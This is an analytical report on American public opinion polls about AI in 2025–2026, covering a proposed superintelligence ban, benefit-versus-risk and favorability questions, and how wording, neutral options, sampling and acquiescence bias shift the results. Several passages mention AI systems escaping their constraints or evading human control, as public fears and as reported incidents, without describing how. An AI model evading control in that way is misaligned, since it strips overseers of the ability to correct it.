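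On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to restrict AI development. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had established safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would also direct the US to seek international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described the bill's level of support as unclear.

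A week later, a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters found that 68% backed the bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). That is 10 points higher than the share who opposed companies building superintelligence in the Bryson Gillette survey. The gap is too large to be explained by sampling error, since the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points by the simple formula. One possible explanation is that the question combined both parts of the bill, so someone who mostly wanted the temporary pause could support it despite doubts about the permanent ban. The poll therefore doesn't show how many voters would support the ban by itself.

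The bill also covers more than the AI that Bryson Gillette described. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, so the ban could apply to AI that only matches people. A second part of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

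The 2025 survey had a separate category for "expert-level AI," described as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Only 17% of adults thought nobody should ever develop it, compared with 30% for superhuman AI. Another 40% wanted to wait until expert-level AI was controllable and safe (Future of Life Institute). Depending on how courts read its definition, the bill could permanently forbid expert-level AI, which most people would accept under the right conditions.

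The AI Policy Institute's poll shows how much support for a ban depends on the alternative. The institute described three policies and asked likely voters to choose between two of them at a time:

- No regulation: AI systems would face no requirements, and users would be responsible for any illegal activity.
- Guardrails: companies would have to build safety measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop people from making biological weapons and to stop AI from evading human control.
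- Ban: it would be illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than today's, until research proved that such systems would be safe.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation or guardrails | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| No regulation or a ban | 17% | 63% | 19% |
| A ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

The ban won easily against no regulation but lost badly to guardrails. No more than 21% of voters can have chosen it both times, so at least two-thirds of the 63% who chose it over no regulation (second row) did not choose it when guardrails were an option.

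The guardrails option had an advantage because its description covered both misuse and loss of control and gave no reason to doubt that the measures would work. A voter who thought nobody knows how to control superintelligence might have wanted to choose guardrails and then discovered that they don't exist. The ban option was at a disadvantage because it covered every system more powerful than those of June 2026, including many that would be far from superintelligent. Some people who rejected it might support a narrower ban.

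The proposal was also for a temporary pause, so the 21% is not an estimate of support for banning superintelligence permanently. *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute's report on the poll, calls the proposal an "outright ban" when comparing it with guardrails and a "temporary ban" when comparing it with no regulation, although respondents read nearly identical descriptions of it.

The closest figure for that is the 30% of adults who said in 2025 that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, just under half of the 64% who did not support developing it. If the same proportion held among the 58% of registered voters who opposed companies building superintelligence in 2026, about 27% of registered voters would have wanted it never to exist. That share could have changed after a summer of AI incidents, and some of them might hesitate to put their view into law.

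## Polls on whether AI's benefits are worth its risks

In July 2026, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked Americans whether AI's benefits were worth its risks. El Baz and Bach (2026), in *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks*, reported that 39% thought they were not, 21% thought they were, and 40% said they did not know enough to judge. Americans who wanted superintelligence never to exist were also a minority.

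Less than half of respondents held the view in the report's title. Slightly more said they didn't know enough, though the one-point difference could easily be due to chance. It is more accurate to say that among Americans who had an opinion, critics outnumbered supporters by almost two to one.

### The Chicago Council survey

The Council conducted its survey from July 10 to 21 and published the AI results on October 29, five days before the midterms. Respondents answered about seven weeks before Amodei's essay and the September debate.

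The Chicago Council on Global Affairs runs this survey every year and reports interviewing 2,148 adults nationwide in July 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. If the 2026 sample was the same size, the margin of error on the gap between the 39% and the 21% would be about 3.3 points, so chance could not explain the 18-point gap.

The question set "social and political risks" against "economic, technological, and scientific benefits", so the economy appears only as a benefit. Someone whose main worry is losing their job to AI has to count unemployment as a social risk or leave it out. Human extinction doesn't fit well under "social and political" either. The question was also about adopting AI, so a respondent could think adoption is worth the risks and still oppose building superintelligence.

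Excluding people who didn't know enough, 65% of respondents (39 / (39 + 21)) thought the benefits were not worth the risks. That figure applies to all Americans only if the undecided would split the same way as everyone else. The share of critics would be 39% if all the undecided came to see AI as worth the risks, and 79% if they all came to the opposite view.

Still, critics would need only 11 more points to reach a majority, which is just over a quarter of the undecided. Supporters would need to win almost three-quarters of the undecided to catch up with critics.

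Some evidence suggests that undecided people are less negative than the rest. In June 2025 the Council and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,022 adults whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI and quantum computing, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster. Smeltz and El Baz reported in *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation* that 51% were concerned, 29% were excited and 19% didn't know enough. People familiar with AI were about as likely to be concerned (50%), but more of them were excited (38%) and fewer didn't know enough (11%). This doesn't prove that learning about AI makes people excited, since enthusiasts may read more about it.

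Some respondents may also have answered "I don't know enough" because the question is hard. Only 16% of respondents in the July 2026 survey said they knew too little to judge whether the government regulates AI enough, so at least 24% of the sample had an opinion on regulation but not on whether AI is worth its risks. A person can want more rules without weighing all of AI's possible benefits and harms.

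The Council's respondents are not generally reluctant to weigh costs against benefits. In *Americans, Foreign Policy, and the 2026 Midterms*, Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues (2026) reported that 68% of Americans thought the war with Iran was not worth fighting and 31% thought it was, leaving only 1% without an answer. The Council may not have offered a don't-know option on the war. But Americans had also seen the war happen, while many of AI's costs and benefits are still in the future.

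### How much did opinion change from 2025?

El Baz and Bach wrote that the share who thought AI was not worth the risks had risen from 27% in 2025 to 39%. The 27% comes from the June 2025 poll with Ipsos, in which 29% thought the benefits were worth the risks and 43% didn't know enough. Critics and supporters were about equal in 2025, but critics had a clear lead a year later.

The 12-point rise is too large to be chance, because the margin of error on the difference between the two polls is about 4 points. However, the 2025 question covered AI and quantum computing together, and only 21% of respondents were at least somewhat familiar with quantum computing. Respondents had also just rated lists of possible benefits and threats, which may have affected their answers.

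The undecided share fell only from 43% to 40% after quantum computing was removed from the question, which suggests that the term had not confused many people in 2025. The larger changes were an 8-point fall in supporters and a 12-point rise in critics. This looks more like a real shift in opinion than an effect of the simpler question, although the size of the shift is uncertain.

### AI as a critical threat

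In the July 2026 survey, 51% of Americans called AI a critical threat to US vital interests in the next ten years. Fewer said the same of China's territorial ambitions, at 41% (Kafura, 2026, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*), or of large numbers of immigrants and refugees, at 35% (Kafura, 2026, *Fewer Americans See Immigration as Critical Threat; Two-Thirds Back Citizenship Path*).

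AI ranks above immigration and China partly because Americans have become less worried about those two. In 2024, 50% called immigration a critical threat, about the same as the share who said this of AI in 2026. In 2022, 52% said it of China.

AI was probably not the threat that Americans most often called critical. In July 2025, three-quarters of Americans called government corruption a critical threat, and the weakening of democracy came second, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Sound the Alarm over Corruption and Democratic Erosion*. AI would have overtaken corruption only if concern about corruption had fallen by more than 20 percentage points in a year.

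Since 51% called AI a critical threat but only 39% thought its benefits were not worth the risks, at least 12% of Americans held the first view without the second. Some of them probably said they didn't know enough about the benefits. Others may have been thinking of China or terrorists using AI. Someone with that fear might want American companies to build AI faster, so the 51% does not measure support for a slowdown.

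The June 2025 poll gives some idea of which dangers people have in mind. Respondents rated five possible threats from AI and quantum computing:

| Possible threat | Called it critical |
|---|---|
| AI-generated misinformation | 62% |
| Loss of personal data privacy and security | 58% |
| Hostile countries or groups decrypting critical data | 51% |
| Job loss | 45% |
| Concentration of power among technology companies | 41% |

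The poll found that many Americans see serious threats in things AI can already do, such as producing false news stories. Its list did not include losing control of AI, so it cannot show how that fear compares with the others.

### Do risks outweigh benefits in other polls?

Unlike the Chicago Council, NBC News found that a majority thought AI had more drawbacks than benefits. In its poll of 1,000 registered voters from February 27 to March 3, 2026, 57% held this view and 34% thought the opposite, according to The Washington Times (2026). The newspaper used the word "costs" for drawbacks, which may be a paraphrase of "risks". The difference could matter because higher electricity bills, for example, are a cost but not necessarily a risk.

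Only 9% of NBC's respondents gave neither answer, compared with 40% in the Council's survey, so NBC probably didn't offer an easy way to say "I don't know enough". Among people who took a side, 63% were negative in NBC's poll and 65% in the Council's. The larger share of people taking a side in NBC's poll seems to be the main reason it found a negative majority while the Council found a plurality.

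Comparing the two polls also suggests how the undecided might split. NBC's negative share is 18 points higher than the Council's, and its positive share is 13 points higher. If the two samples had similar views, about 58% of the people who take a side only when pressed would be negative, which is the same lean as everyone else's but weaker. The estimate is rough because NBC interviewed registered voters rather than all Americans and did so four months earlier.

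The lead almost disappeared in a survey that the polling company Verasight conducted from May 13 to 18, 2026. According to Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026), 35% agreed that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, 37% disagreed, and 27% did neither. With 1,000 respondents, the 2-point gap is too small to show which view was more common.

Verasight's wording probably increased the share of positive answers. Respondents read only the favorable claim, and some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them. When YouGov offered 1,128 adults a balanced set of answers in August 2025, 36% said that AI's drawbacks for society outweigh its benefits, 25% said the reverse, 20% said they were about equal and 19% didn't know.

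### More harm than good in daily life?

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 53% of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 34% thought it would do more good than harm, and 13% gave no opinion. The results had hardly changed since March, despite the summer's incidents and warnings.

This stability may be partly because the question was about daily life. A story about an AI system escaping its constraints could make someone more afraid for humanity without changing what they expect from the chatbot at work or the automated voice at their bank. The 53% figure therefore leaves out much of what people might hope for or fear from AI in the long run, such as new medicines or a catastrophe.

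Gallup (2026) asked a similar question but offered a middle answer. In its survey with Bentley University, 39% of adults said AI does more harm than good, and 52% said it does equal amounts of both. According to Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, 9% said it does more good than harm. The negative share is 14 points lower than in Quinnipiac's results, and the positive share is 25 points lower. Many people who choose "more good" when they have two options apparently think AI does equal amounts of good and harm.

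Roser compared five surveys with different wordings and found more negative than positive answers in every one. Verasight's near tie is a reminder that the size of the lead depends heavily on the question. The last column of this table shows the negative answers as a share of all answers that took a side:

| Pollster | Fieldwork | Publication | Population and sample size | Negative | Positive | Middle answer | No opinion | Negative among those taking a side |
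|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Council and Ipsos (AI and quantum computing) | June 27–29, 2025 | 2025 | 1,022 adults | 27% | 29% | – | 43% | 48% |
| YouGov | August 14–16, 2025 | 2025 | 1,128 adults | 36% | 25% | 20% | 19% | 59% |
| NBC News | February 27–March 3, 2026 | By March 12, 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | 57% | 34% | – | 9% | 63% |
| Verasight | May 13–18, 2026 | 2026 | 1,000 Americans | 37% | 35% | 27% | – | 51% |
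| Gallup and Bentley University | 2026 | 2026 | Adults | 39% | 9% | 52% | – | 81% |
| Chicago Council | July 10–21, 2026 | October 29, 2026 | Americans | 39% | 21% | – | 40% | 65% |
| Quinnipiac | – | September 30, 2026 | Adults | 53% | 34% | – | 13% | 61% |

### Can people expect large benefits and still dislike the bargain?

In an Economist/YouGov poll from September 18 to 21, 2026, many Americans expected AI to bring large benefits, even as their worries grew (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The share who called AI's risks very serious ranged from 29% of Republicans to 53% of Democrats, so it was probably a little over 40% among all adults.

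Someone can expect large benefits from AI, think a disaster is very unlikely and still tell a pollster that AI isn't worth the risk. Suppose they are sure that AI will bring benefits worth 100 points on some scale, but see a 5% chance of a disaster that would do 3,000 points of harm. The expected harm is 0.05 × 3,000 = 150 points, which is 50 more than the benefits.

People may also expect the benefits to go to someone else. In an Economist and YouGov poll from May 9 to 11, 2026, 64% of Americans doubted that AI's gains would benefit everyone, and only 8% thought it very likely, according to TechRadar. A worker who expects AI to make the country richer but eliminate their own job has good reason to think the benefits aren't worth the risks. YouGov (2026) reported that young adults in that poll were more likely than older people to believe that everyone would benefit, but also more likely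 to worry that AI would replace jobs they depend on.

Some people are less pessimistic about AI's effect on themselves than about its effect on the country. In the Economist/YouGov poll of May 29 to June 1, Americans were split on how AI would affect their own lives, but more expected it to hurt the economy than to help it. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* (2026) reports that the most common answer about their own lives was a "somewhat positive" effect, at 28%, while 19% expected a somewhat negative effect and 16% a very negative one. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in early 2026 about AI's effect on the United States over the next decade, 42% expected it to be negative and 17% positive.

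In the June 2025 poll by the Chicago Council and Ipsos, 51% of adults considered diagnosing diseases and recommending treatments a very important benefit of AI and quantum computing, and 62% considered misinformation a critical threat. At least 13% must therefore have seen both a very important benefit and a critical threat, and the true share is probably much higher.

At the start of that poll, 51% said they were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 27% later said its benefits were not worth the risks. So nearly half or more of the concerned group must have thought the benefits were worth the risks or felt unable to judge.

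Many other Americans don't expect large benefits from AI. When Pew Research Center asked people in June 2025 to rate AI's risks and benefits for society separately, 57% rated the risks as high and 25% rated the benefits as high. The "many" in YouGov's poll who expect big benefits may therefore still be a minority, although expectations could have risen in the 15 months between the two polls.

Pew also asked respondents to explain their ratings. Among those who rated the benefits as high, 23% said AI would expand human and technological abilities, such as by speeding up medical progress. Among those who rated the benefits as low, about a third were concerned that AI would erode human abilities and connections. This concern was also the most common reason for rating the risks as high. Someone who thinks AI makes people worse at thinking for themselves may for that reason rate its risks as high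 and its benefits as low.

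## How question wording and sampling change the results

In Verasight's survey, negative answers barely outnumbered positive ones, and some polls that ask whether people like AI find more positive answers than negative ones. NBC News (2026) found that 26% of registered voters felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reported nearly the opposite result from a poll a few months later by the polling company HarrisX, in which 56% of registered voters had a favorable view and 36% an unfavorable one. In early October, the progressive polling project Navigator Research found an almost even split of 46% to 45% (*Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling*, 2026).

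Net favorability was therefore −20, +20 and +1. The 30-point gap between the favorable shares in the NBC and HarrisX polls is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on that difference is about 4 points.

The table adds two more polls that help to explain the gap. The "other" column is whatever remains after the listed answers.

| Pollster | Fieldwork | Publication | Population and sample size | Favorable | Unfavorable | Neutral | Other | Net |
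|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | February 27–March 3, 2026 | March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | 26% | 46% | 27% | 1% | −20 |
| Fox News | April 17–20, 2026 | April 2026 | 1,001 registered voters | 43% | 54% | – | 3% | −11 |
| HarrisX | July 2026 | July 23, 2026 | 2,011 registered voters | 56% | 36% | – | 8% | +20 |
| Harris Poll | – | August 2026 | – | 48% | 26% | 25% | 1% | +22 |
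| Navigator Research | October 1–5, 2026 | October 20, 2026 | Americans | 46% | 45% | – | 9% | +1 |

### What does a neutral answer change?

NBC's respondents rated a list of names on a five-point scale from "very positive" to "very negative", with "neutral" in the middle. Fox News (2026) asked about "artificial intelligence technology" roughly seven weeks later and offered only favorable and unfavorable, though respondents could volunteer that they couldn't say. Both polls interviewed about 1,000 registered voters, most by telephone and the rest through a link in a text message.

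Five other names appeared on both lists, which makes it possible to check whether the missing neutral answer mattered:

| Name | NBC: positive | NBC: neutral | NBC: negative | Fox: favorable | Fox: unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 41% | 6% | 53% | 40% | 60% |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | 38% | 6% | 56% | 42% | 58% |
| Republican Party | 37% | 12% | 51% | 42% | 58% |
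| Democratic Party | 30% | 17% | 52% | 42% | 58% |
| Sanctuary cities | 33% | 18% | 43% | 38% | 55% |
| AI | 26% | 27% | 46% | 43% | 54% |

Trump's favorable share was nearly the same in both polls because few voters are neutral about him. Of the six, AI had the most neutral answers in NBC's poll and the largest increase in favorable share from NBC's poll to Fox's, 17 points. This suggests that the increase came from the answer options, not from a sudden improvement in AI's reputation that spring.

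Offering a neutral answer also affects how AI ranks against other names in a poll. AI had the second-lowest positive share of the 14 names on NBC's list, ahead of only Iran. On Fox's list of seven, it had the second-highest favorable share, behind Melania Trump. AI's share was much lower than ICE's in the NBC poll but slightly higher in the Fox poll.

AI's favorable share was 17 points higher in Fox's poll than in NBC's, and its unfavorable share was 8 points higher. If the answer options were the only difference between the polls, about two-thirds of the neutral voters who took a side leaned favorable. Their answers would then explain why net favorability was −20 in NBC's poll and −11 in Fox's, which is 9 of the 40 points between NBC and HarrisX.

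The neutral option can't explain the rest of the gap between the two polls. Suppose HarrisX offered no neutral answer, and every neutral voter in NBC's poll would have chosen "favorable" without one. NBC's favorable share would then be 53%, close to HarrisX's 56%. But its unfavorable share would still be 46%, 10 points above HarrisX's, because removing a neutral answer gives people who chose "unfavorable" no reason to switch.

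*Harris Poll finds AI curiosity outpaces trust* (2026) reports that 48% of respondents were positive about AI, 26% were negative and 25% were neutral. The poll came from The Harris Poll, a separate company that works with HarrisX on some surveys. Its result was nearly the reverse of NBC's, with almost the same neutral share. The published summary gave no sample size or fieldwork dates, so the poll is weak evidence of what Americans think, but it shows that offering a neutral answer doesn't always produce a negative result.

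### Could different voters or dates explain the gap?

NBC, Fox and HarrisX all polled registered voters, so the choice of population doesn't explain why their results differ. A different mix of ages wouldn't explain it either, although age mattered a lot in NBC's poll. The Washington Times reported that poll's net favorability as −44 among men aged 18 to 34, −41 among women of that age and +2 among men over 50. People under 35 made up about a quarter of the sample, and without them the net result is still about −12.

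HarrisX's finding of 56% support among all voters is unusually high, about the same as Fox's April poll found in the groups that like AI most. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that in the Fox poll, 57% of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement had a favorable opinion of AI, as did 54% of voters with household incomes of $100,000 or more.

Other polls cast doubt on whether opinion really improved between April and July. In July, the Chicago Council found that nearly twice as many Americans said AI was not worth its risks as said it was. Navigator's September survey found a net favorability of −9, close to Fox's −11. If the improvement was real, AI became far more popular within three months and lost most of that gain within the next two.

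### How did the pollsters find their respondents?

That leaves recruitment as one of the more likely explanations. HarrisX's summary of its AI poll doesn't describe how the company found its respondents, but the company often uses opt-in panels. For example, for the Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll (2026), HarrisX and The Harris Poll surveyed 1,776 registered voters from several opt-in panels online on July 11 and 12. They weighted the answers for age, income, education, party and other traits, and adjusted for how likely each person was to be online.

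That last adjustment deals with part of the problem, but it can't correct for volunteers who like new technology more than other people do.

Navigator's October figures suggest how large this effect could be. In that survey, 56% of Americans used AI weekly, but only 35% of people with an unfavorable view of AI used it. If the 35% also refers to weekly use, then about 28% of weekly users had an unfavorable view (0.35 × 0.45 / 0.56), compared with about 66% of everyone else. In a panel where 76% of members used AI weekly, the unfavorable share would fall from 45% to about 37%, almost exactly what HarrisX found. There is no evidence that HarrisX's sample was this skewed toward AI users, but the calculation shows that recruitment could matter as much as the answer options.

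Opt-in panels can also contain people who don't read the questions. Panel companies usually pay for completed surveys, so some members click through as fast as they can. In an extreme example from Roser, 20% of Americans under 30 in an opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked the same question in its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

If the true figure is 3%, careless respondents who click at random between "agree" and "disagree" would have to make up about 36% of the sample to raise the result to 20%, since about half of them would agree. If they always clicked "agree", about 18% would be enough.

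Careless answers distort results most when the true share is very small, as in this case. Opinion on AI is more evenly divided, and random clicking only pulls the result toward an even split. It could turn Fox's −11 into −8, but never into +20. To raise Fox's 43% favorable to HarrisX's 56%, about 23% of respondents would have to choose "favorable" regardless of their opinion. Carelessness alone therefore probably does not explain the HarrisX result.

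People who want the payment for a survey can now have a chatbot fill it in, and its answers will probably look more careful than a bored human's. Pollsters often try to catch inattentive people with instructions such as "select the third answer", which a chatbot can easily follow. The chatbot's answers about AI may not be random, so they could push the results in one direction. Inviting people through randomly chosen home addresses makes large-scale cheating harder, because nobody can create thousands of addresses to join the panel.

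### Earlier questions and sponsors

NBC's respondents rated Trump's overall performance and his handling of immigration, Iran and inflation before they rated AI. Fox's respondents first answered 13 questions about Trump and the administration. Both pollsters randomized the order of names in the list, so AI didn't always follow the same name, but every respondent had just answered questions about politics. This may have made some of them more critical of AI, especially Democrats, who had seen AI executives visit the White House.

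HarrisX also found, according to Barrab, that 72% of respondents agreed that AI could help people spend less time on repetitive tasks, and 71% believed that it was the start of a new industrial revolution. HarrisX's summary doesn't give the order of the questions. These two could have affected respondents' overall opinion only if they came first, by giving respondents a useful application to think about.

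It also doesn't name a sponsor. Respondents usually don't know who is paying for a survey, so a sponsor mostly affects the results by choosing the questions and which findings to publish. The New York Post described the HarrisX poll as "exclusively obtained", which means somebody chose to give it to one newspaper. If the result had been 36% favorable and 56% unfavorable, that person might have kept it private. Navigator's politics seem less important here, because a progressive group has no obvious reason to want an even split.

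The neutral answer explains part of the difference between the NBC and HarrisX results, perhaps a quarter. The rest could come from recruitment, earlier questions, the exact wording or selective publication, but the published information isn't enough to show how much each contributed.

### More negative than positive, no matter how you ask?

Roser avoided much of this uncertainty by leaving out opt-in polls. The comparison, which Our World in Data published on November 16, 2026, includes five surveys of US adults, all with probability-based samples:

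| Pollster | Fieldwork | Sample size | What respondents judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | March 19–23, 2026 | 1,397 | More harm or more good |
| Gallup and Bentley University | May 4–11, 2026 | 3,270 | More harm, more good or equal amounts |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19, 2026 | 1,320 | Negative or positive view of AI |
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28, 2026 | 3,488 | More concerned or more excited |
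| Ipsos, for ABC News and The Washington Post | October 9–13, 2026 | 2,545 | Bad or good for society |

Quinnipiac called randomly generated telephone numbers. The other four surveys used panels that pollsters had recruited at random, mostly by mail. Roser found more negative than positive answers in all five surveys. The gap was widest in Pew's, where 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% equally concerned and excited.

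Roser's title, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, is too strong if taken literally. Polls by HarrisX and The Harris Poll found more Americans positive than negative. In a December 2025 survey of 1,000 registered voters for the Napolitan News Service, 41% said AI was good for America and 40% said it was bad. *What does the public think about AI*, a literature review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also found mixed evidence on whether people are more positive or negative.

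The five surveys support a narrower claim, that randomly recruited Americans are more negative than positive across several different questions. The HarrisX poll doesn't refute this, because it may not have used a random sample. Roser also had a good reason for the exclusion that was unrelated to AI, so he wasn't discarding polls because their results were inconvenient.

None of the five polls in Roser's comparison asked simply whether people have a favorable or unfavorable view of AI, so the comparison couldn't show whether that wording caused the HarrisX result. But Fox did ask for favorable or unfavorable opinions, drew its sample at random from a national voter file, and found a negative majority. That makes wording a less likely explanation for HarrisX's result and recruitment a more likely one.

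### Does it matter which use of AI people have in mind?

A favorability question leaves respondents to decide what "AI" means, and their opinions differ widely between uses. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's early-2026 survey, 17% of respondents were positive about AI's impact on the United States and 42% were negative, but 57% were positive about its impact on medical research and 16% were negative. Net opinion was 66 points higher for medical research, a larger difference than the gap between NBC and HarrisX, even though the sample, date and answer options were the same.

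Fox's April poll showed a similar range. Voters said by 63% to 13% that AI hurts rather than helps people's privacy, but by 38% to 32% that it helps US competitiveness with other countries. The answers are compatible, since a person can reasonably like AI in medicine and dislike what it does to privacy. But when a question is about AI in general, a news story or an earlier question can affect which of these respondents think about, and therefore how they answer.

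An example inside the question can also change the results. The Napolitan survey asked about "artificial intelligence (AI) programs like ChatGPT", which many people know as a handy tool. In Fox's survey earlier the same week, which didn't single out ChatGPT, 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI (Balara). Worrying about AI is different from thinking it is bad for America, so the ChatGPT example is only one possible reason the results differ.

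Definitions can also change what a long-running survey measures. When Pew first asked its question about concern and excitement in 2021, it described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, and gave the fairly harmless examples of "recognizing speech or pictures". Pew later dropped the description but treats all the results as one trend.

Survey questions about superintelligence have to define it, and respondents judge the definition as much as the word. Bryson Gillette's survey described it as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, which sounds more threatening than "a very advanced computer program" would. The government's decision to call all AI "super intelligence" probably caused little confusion in that survey, which took place around the time Trump signed the order. In Navigator Research's survey a few days later, 59% of Americans had still heard little or nothing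 about the new name.

### How firm are these opinions?

Many people seem to have no settled view of AI, which makes their answers easier to change. Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, that Pew often offers a "not sure" option and that on some questions a percentage in the high teens or low twenties choose it. About twice that share, 40%, told the Chicago Council they didn't know enough to judge AI's risks and benefits, perhaps because weighing the two is harder than reporting a feeling. Pew also avoids technical terms such as "algorithmic bias".

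The polls are more consistent on strong opinions. In three of them, people with strongly negative views of AI outnumbered those with strongly positive views by at least two to one. In NBC's poll, 22% were very negative and 5% very positive. In Fox's, 26% were strongly unfavorable and 11% strongly favorable. In the Ipsos survey of October 2026, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good. The Napolitan survey was an exception, with 16% saying very bad and 15% very good.

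Most people who like AI like it only somewhat, and some of them choose "neutral" when a poll offers it. This may be why adding a neutral option lowers the favorable share much more than the unfavorable one.

### Agreeing with whatever the pollster says

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, may have made the results of Verasight's survey more favorable to AI. It may also have raised the 72% and 71% in the HarrisX poll if the company asked people whether they agreed with single statements. The same tendency could have inflated the AI Policy Institute's finding that 82% agreed companies should hold off on smarter-than-human systems.

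A pollster can measure the effect by showing one random half of the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose a fraction a of people agree with anything, and a fraction t of the others really hold the view in the statement. Then:

share agreeing with the statement = a + (1 − a)t

share agreeing with its opposite = a + (1 − a)(1 − t)

The two shares add up to 1 + a, so the amount above 100% is the share who agree with anything. If 82% agreed that companies should hold off and 30% agreed that they should not, the sum would be 112% and a would be 12%. Solving the first equation for t then gives 0.70 / 0.88, or about 80%, so the true majority would be almost as large as it looked. If 50% had agreed with the opposite statement, a would be 32% and t would fall to about 74%. The model assumes that everyone has an opinion, so real data would be messier, but these results suggest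 that acquiescence alone is unlikely to have created a majority this large.

### Careful development or a race with China?

Pollsters can avoid acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented, by making people choose between two positions, but then the reasons attached to each position affect the answers. For example, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters from December 12 to 15, 2025, whether they preferred careful AI development to manage potential risks to the US or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in 10 chose careful development and 2 in 10 chose rapid development.

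Respondents who want AI to develop rapidly because it might cure diseases have to either endorse a race with China or choose the careful approach. Those who fear China and think careless development would help China have no obvious answer.

Bevan reported that when Fox asked about AI's current pace in January 2026, without mentioning China, 6 in 10 said "too quickly". If opinion hadn't changed in the six weeks since the December question, about 20% of voters wanted a careful approach but didn't think AI was moving too quickly. Only 6% said "too slowly" in January, so most of the people who chose rapid development in December must have been content with the current pace or found it too fast.

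The mention of China may also have changed which groups looked cautious. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to prefer the careful approach, but in January the older group was more worried about AI's pace. Older voters may dislike how fast AI is moving and still not want China to get ahead. Fox's April poll fits this explanation, since voters 65 and over thought AI was mostly harmful in every area except competitiveness with other countries.

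Even so, the China argument persuaded only a fifth of voters. That is close to the 23% who chose quick development in the Axios Harris poll of May 2025, where the argument for speed was faster breakthroughs. In May 2026, Fox asked voters to choose between a third pair of goals, protecting the public interest and promoting innovation, and most again chose the more cautious option (Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Caution was more popular than speed in all three polls, but it was always described in appealing words such as "careful", "get it right" and "public interest". A tougher test would describe the cautious option as delaying medical treatments or letting China take the lead.

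### How an experiment could separate the causes

Two polls almost never differ in just one way, so these comparisons can rarely isolate the effect of any one difference. A wording experiment isolates the effect of wording by randomly assigning each respondent in one sample to one version of the question. The two groups then have the same population, date, recruitment method and sponsor, so any difference beyond chance comes from the wording.

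The 17-point effect of the neutral answer is an estimate from two separate polls, not an experimental result, because Fox used a single version of its favorability question and NBC asked all its respondents to rate AI on the same five-step scale. NBC already splits its sample for other purposes. For instance, it asked only half its respondents to rate the comedian Stephen Colbert, which leaves time for other questions.

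An experiment on the neutral answer would be easy to run. With 1,000 respondents split into two groups of 500, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500), or about 6 points. A 17-point effect would be clear, but an ordinary poll could miss a 4-point effect from mentioning China, even with a perfect experimental design. Reducing the margin to 3 points would require about 4,300 respondents.

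### Which October findings depend on one wording?

The finding that most Americans think AI is developing too fast is among the most robust. Differently worded questions gave results close to the 64% that Ortutay and Sanders reported in October, and only the survey for Alex Bores's organization gave a clearly lower figure. Two differently worded September polls, by CBS News and Quinnipiac, support the finding that Americans prefer slowing AI to stopping it.

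Negative views outnumber positive ones nearly as consistently among randomly recruited respondents, though the margin depends on the answer options. In online polls where respondents opt in or the recruitment method is unclear, even which view is more common can change.

In Bryson Gillette's poll, 58% opposed companies building superintelligence, a figure that comes from a single question. Other surveys with different wordings also found that most people want restrictions on such systems, so majority unease probably doesn't depend on that question. But the exact percentage does depend on how the question was worded, as does the 61% who expected humans to keep little or no control. No other pollster had a comparable number for either that fall, and a different definition or an added argument about China could change both.

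People can have a favorable opinion of AI and still want it to slow down. If HarrisX was right that 56% of voters like AI, and 64% think it is developing too fast, then at least 20% hold both views. The HarrisX poll therefore challenges the claim that Americans dislike AI, but not the finding that they want it to develop more slowly.

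## Repeated surveys: how far opinion has moved

Semafor reported that attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then worsened in 2026. Only surveys that repeat the same question can test this, because a change in wording or recruitment can shift a result by many points even if nobody changes their mind. Long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare, according to Our World in Data.

Comparing two rounds of the same survey cancels out errors that stay constant. If a panel always overstates the share of people who like AI by 8 points, both results will be 8 points too high, but the change between them will be correct. Even an opt-in panel can therefore measure change fairly well, unless its members' views change differently from everyone else's.

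### When did opinion turn?

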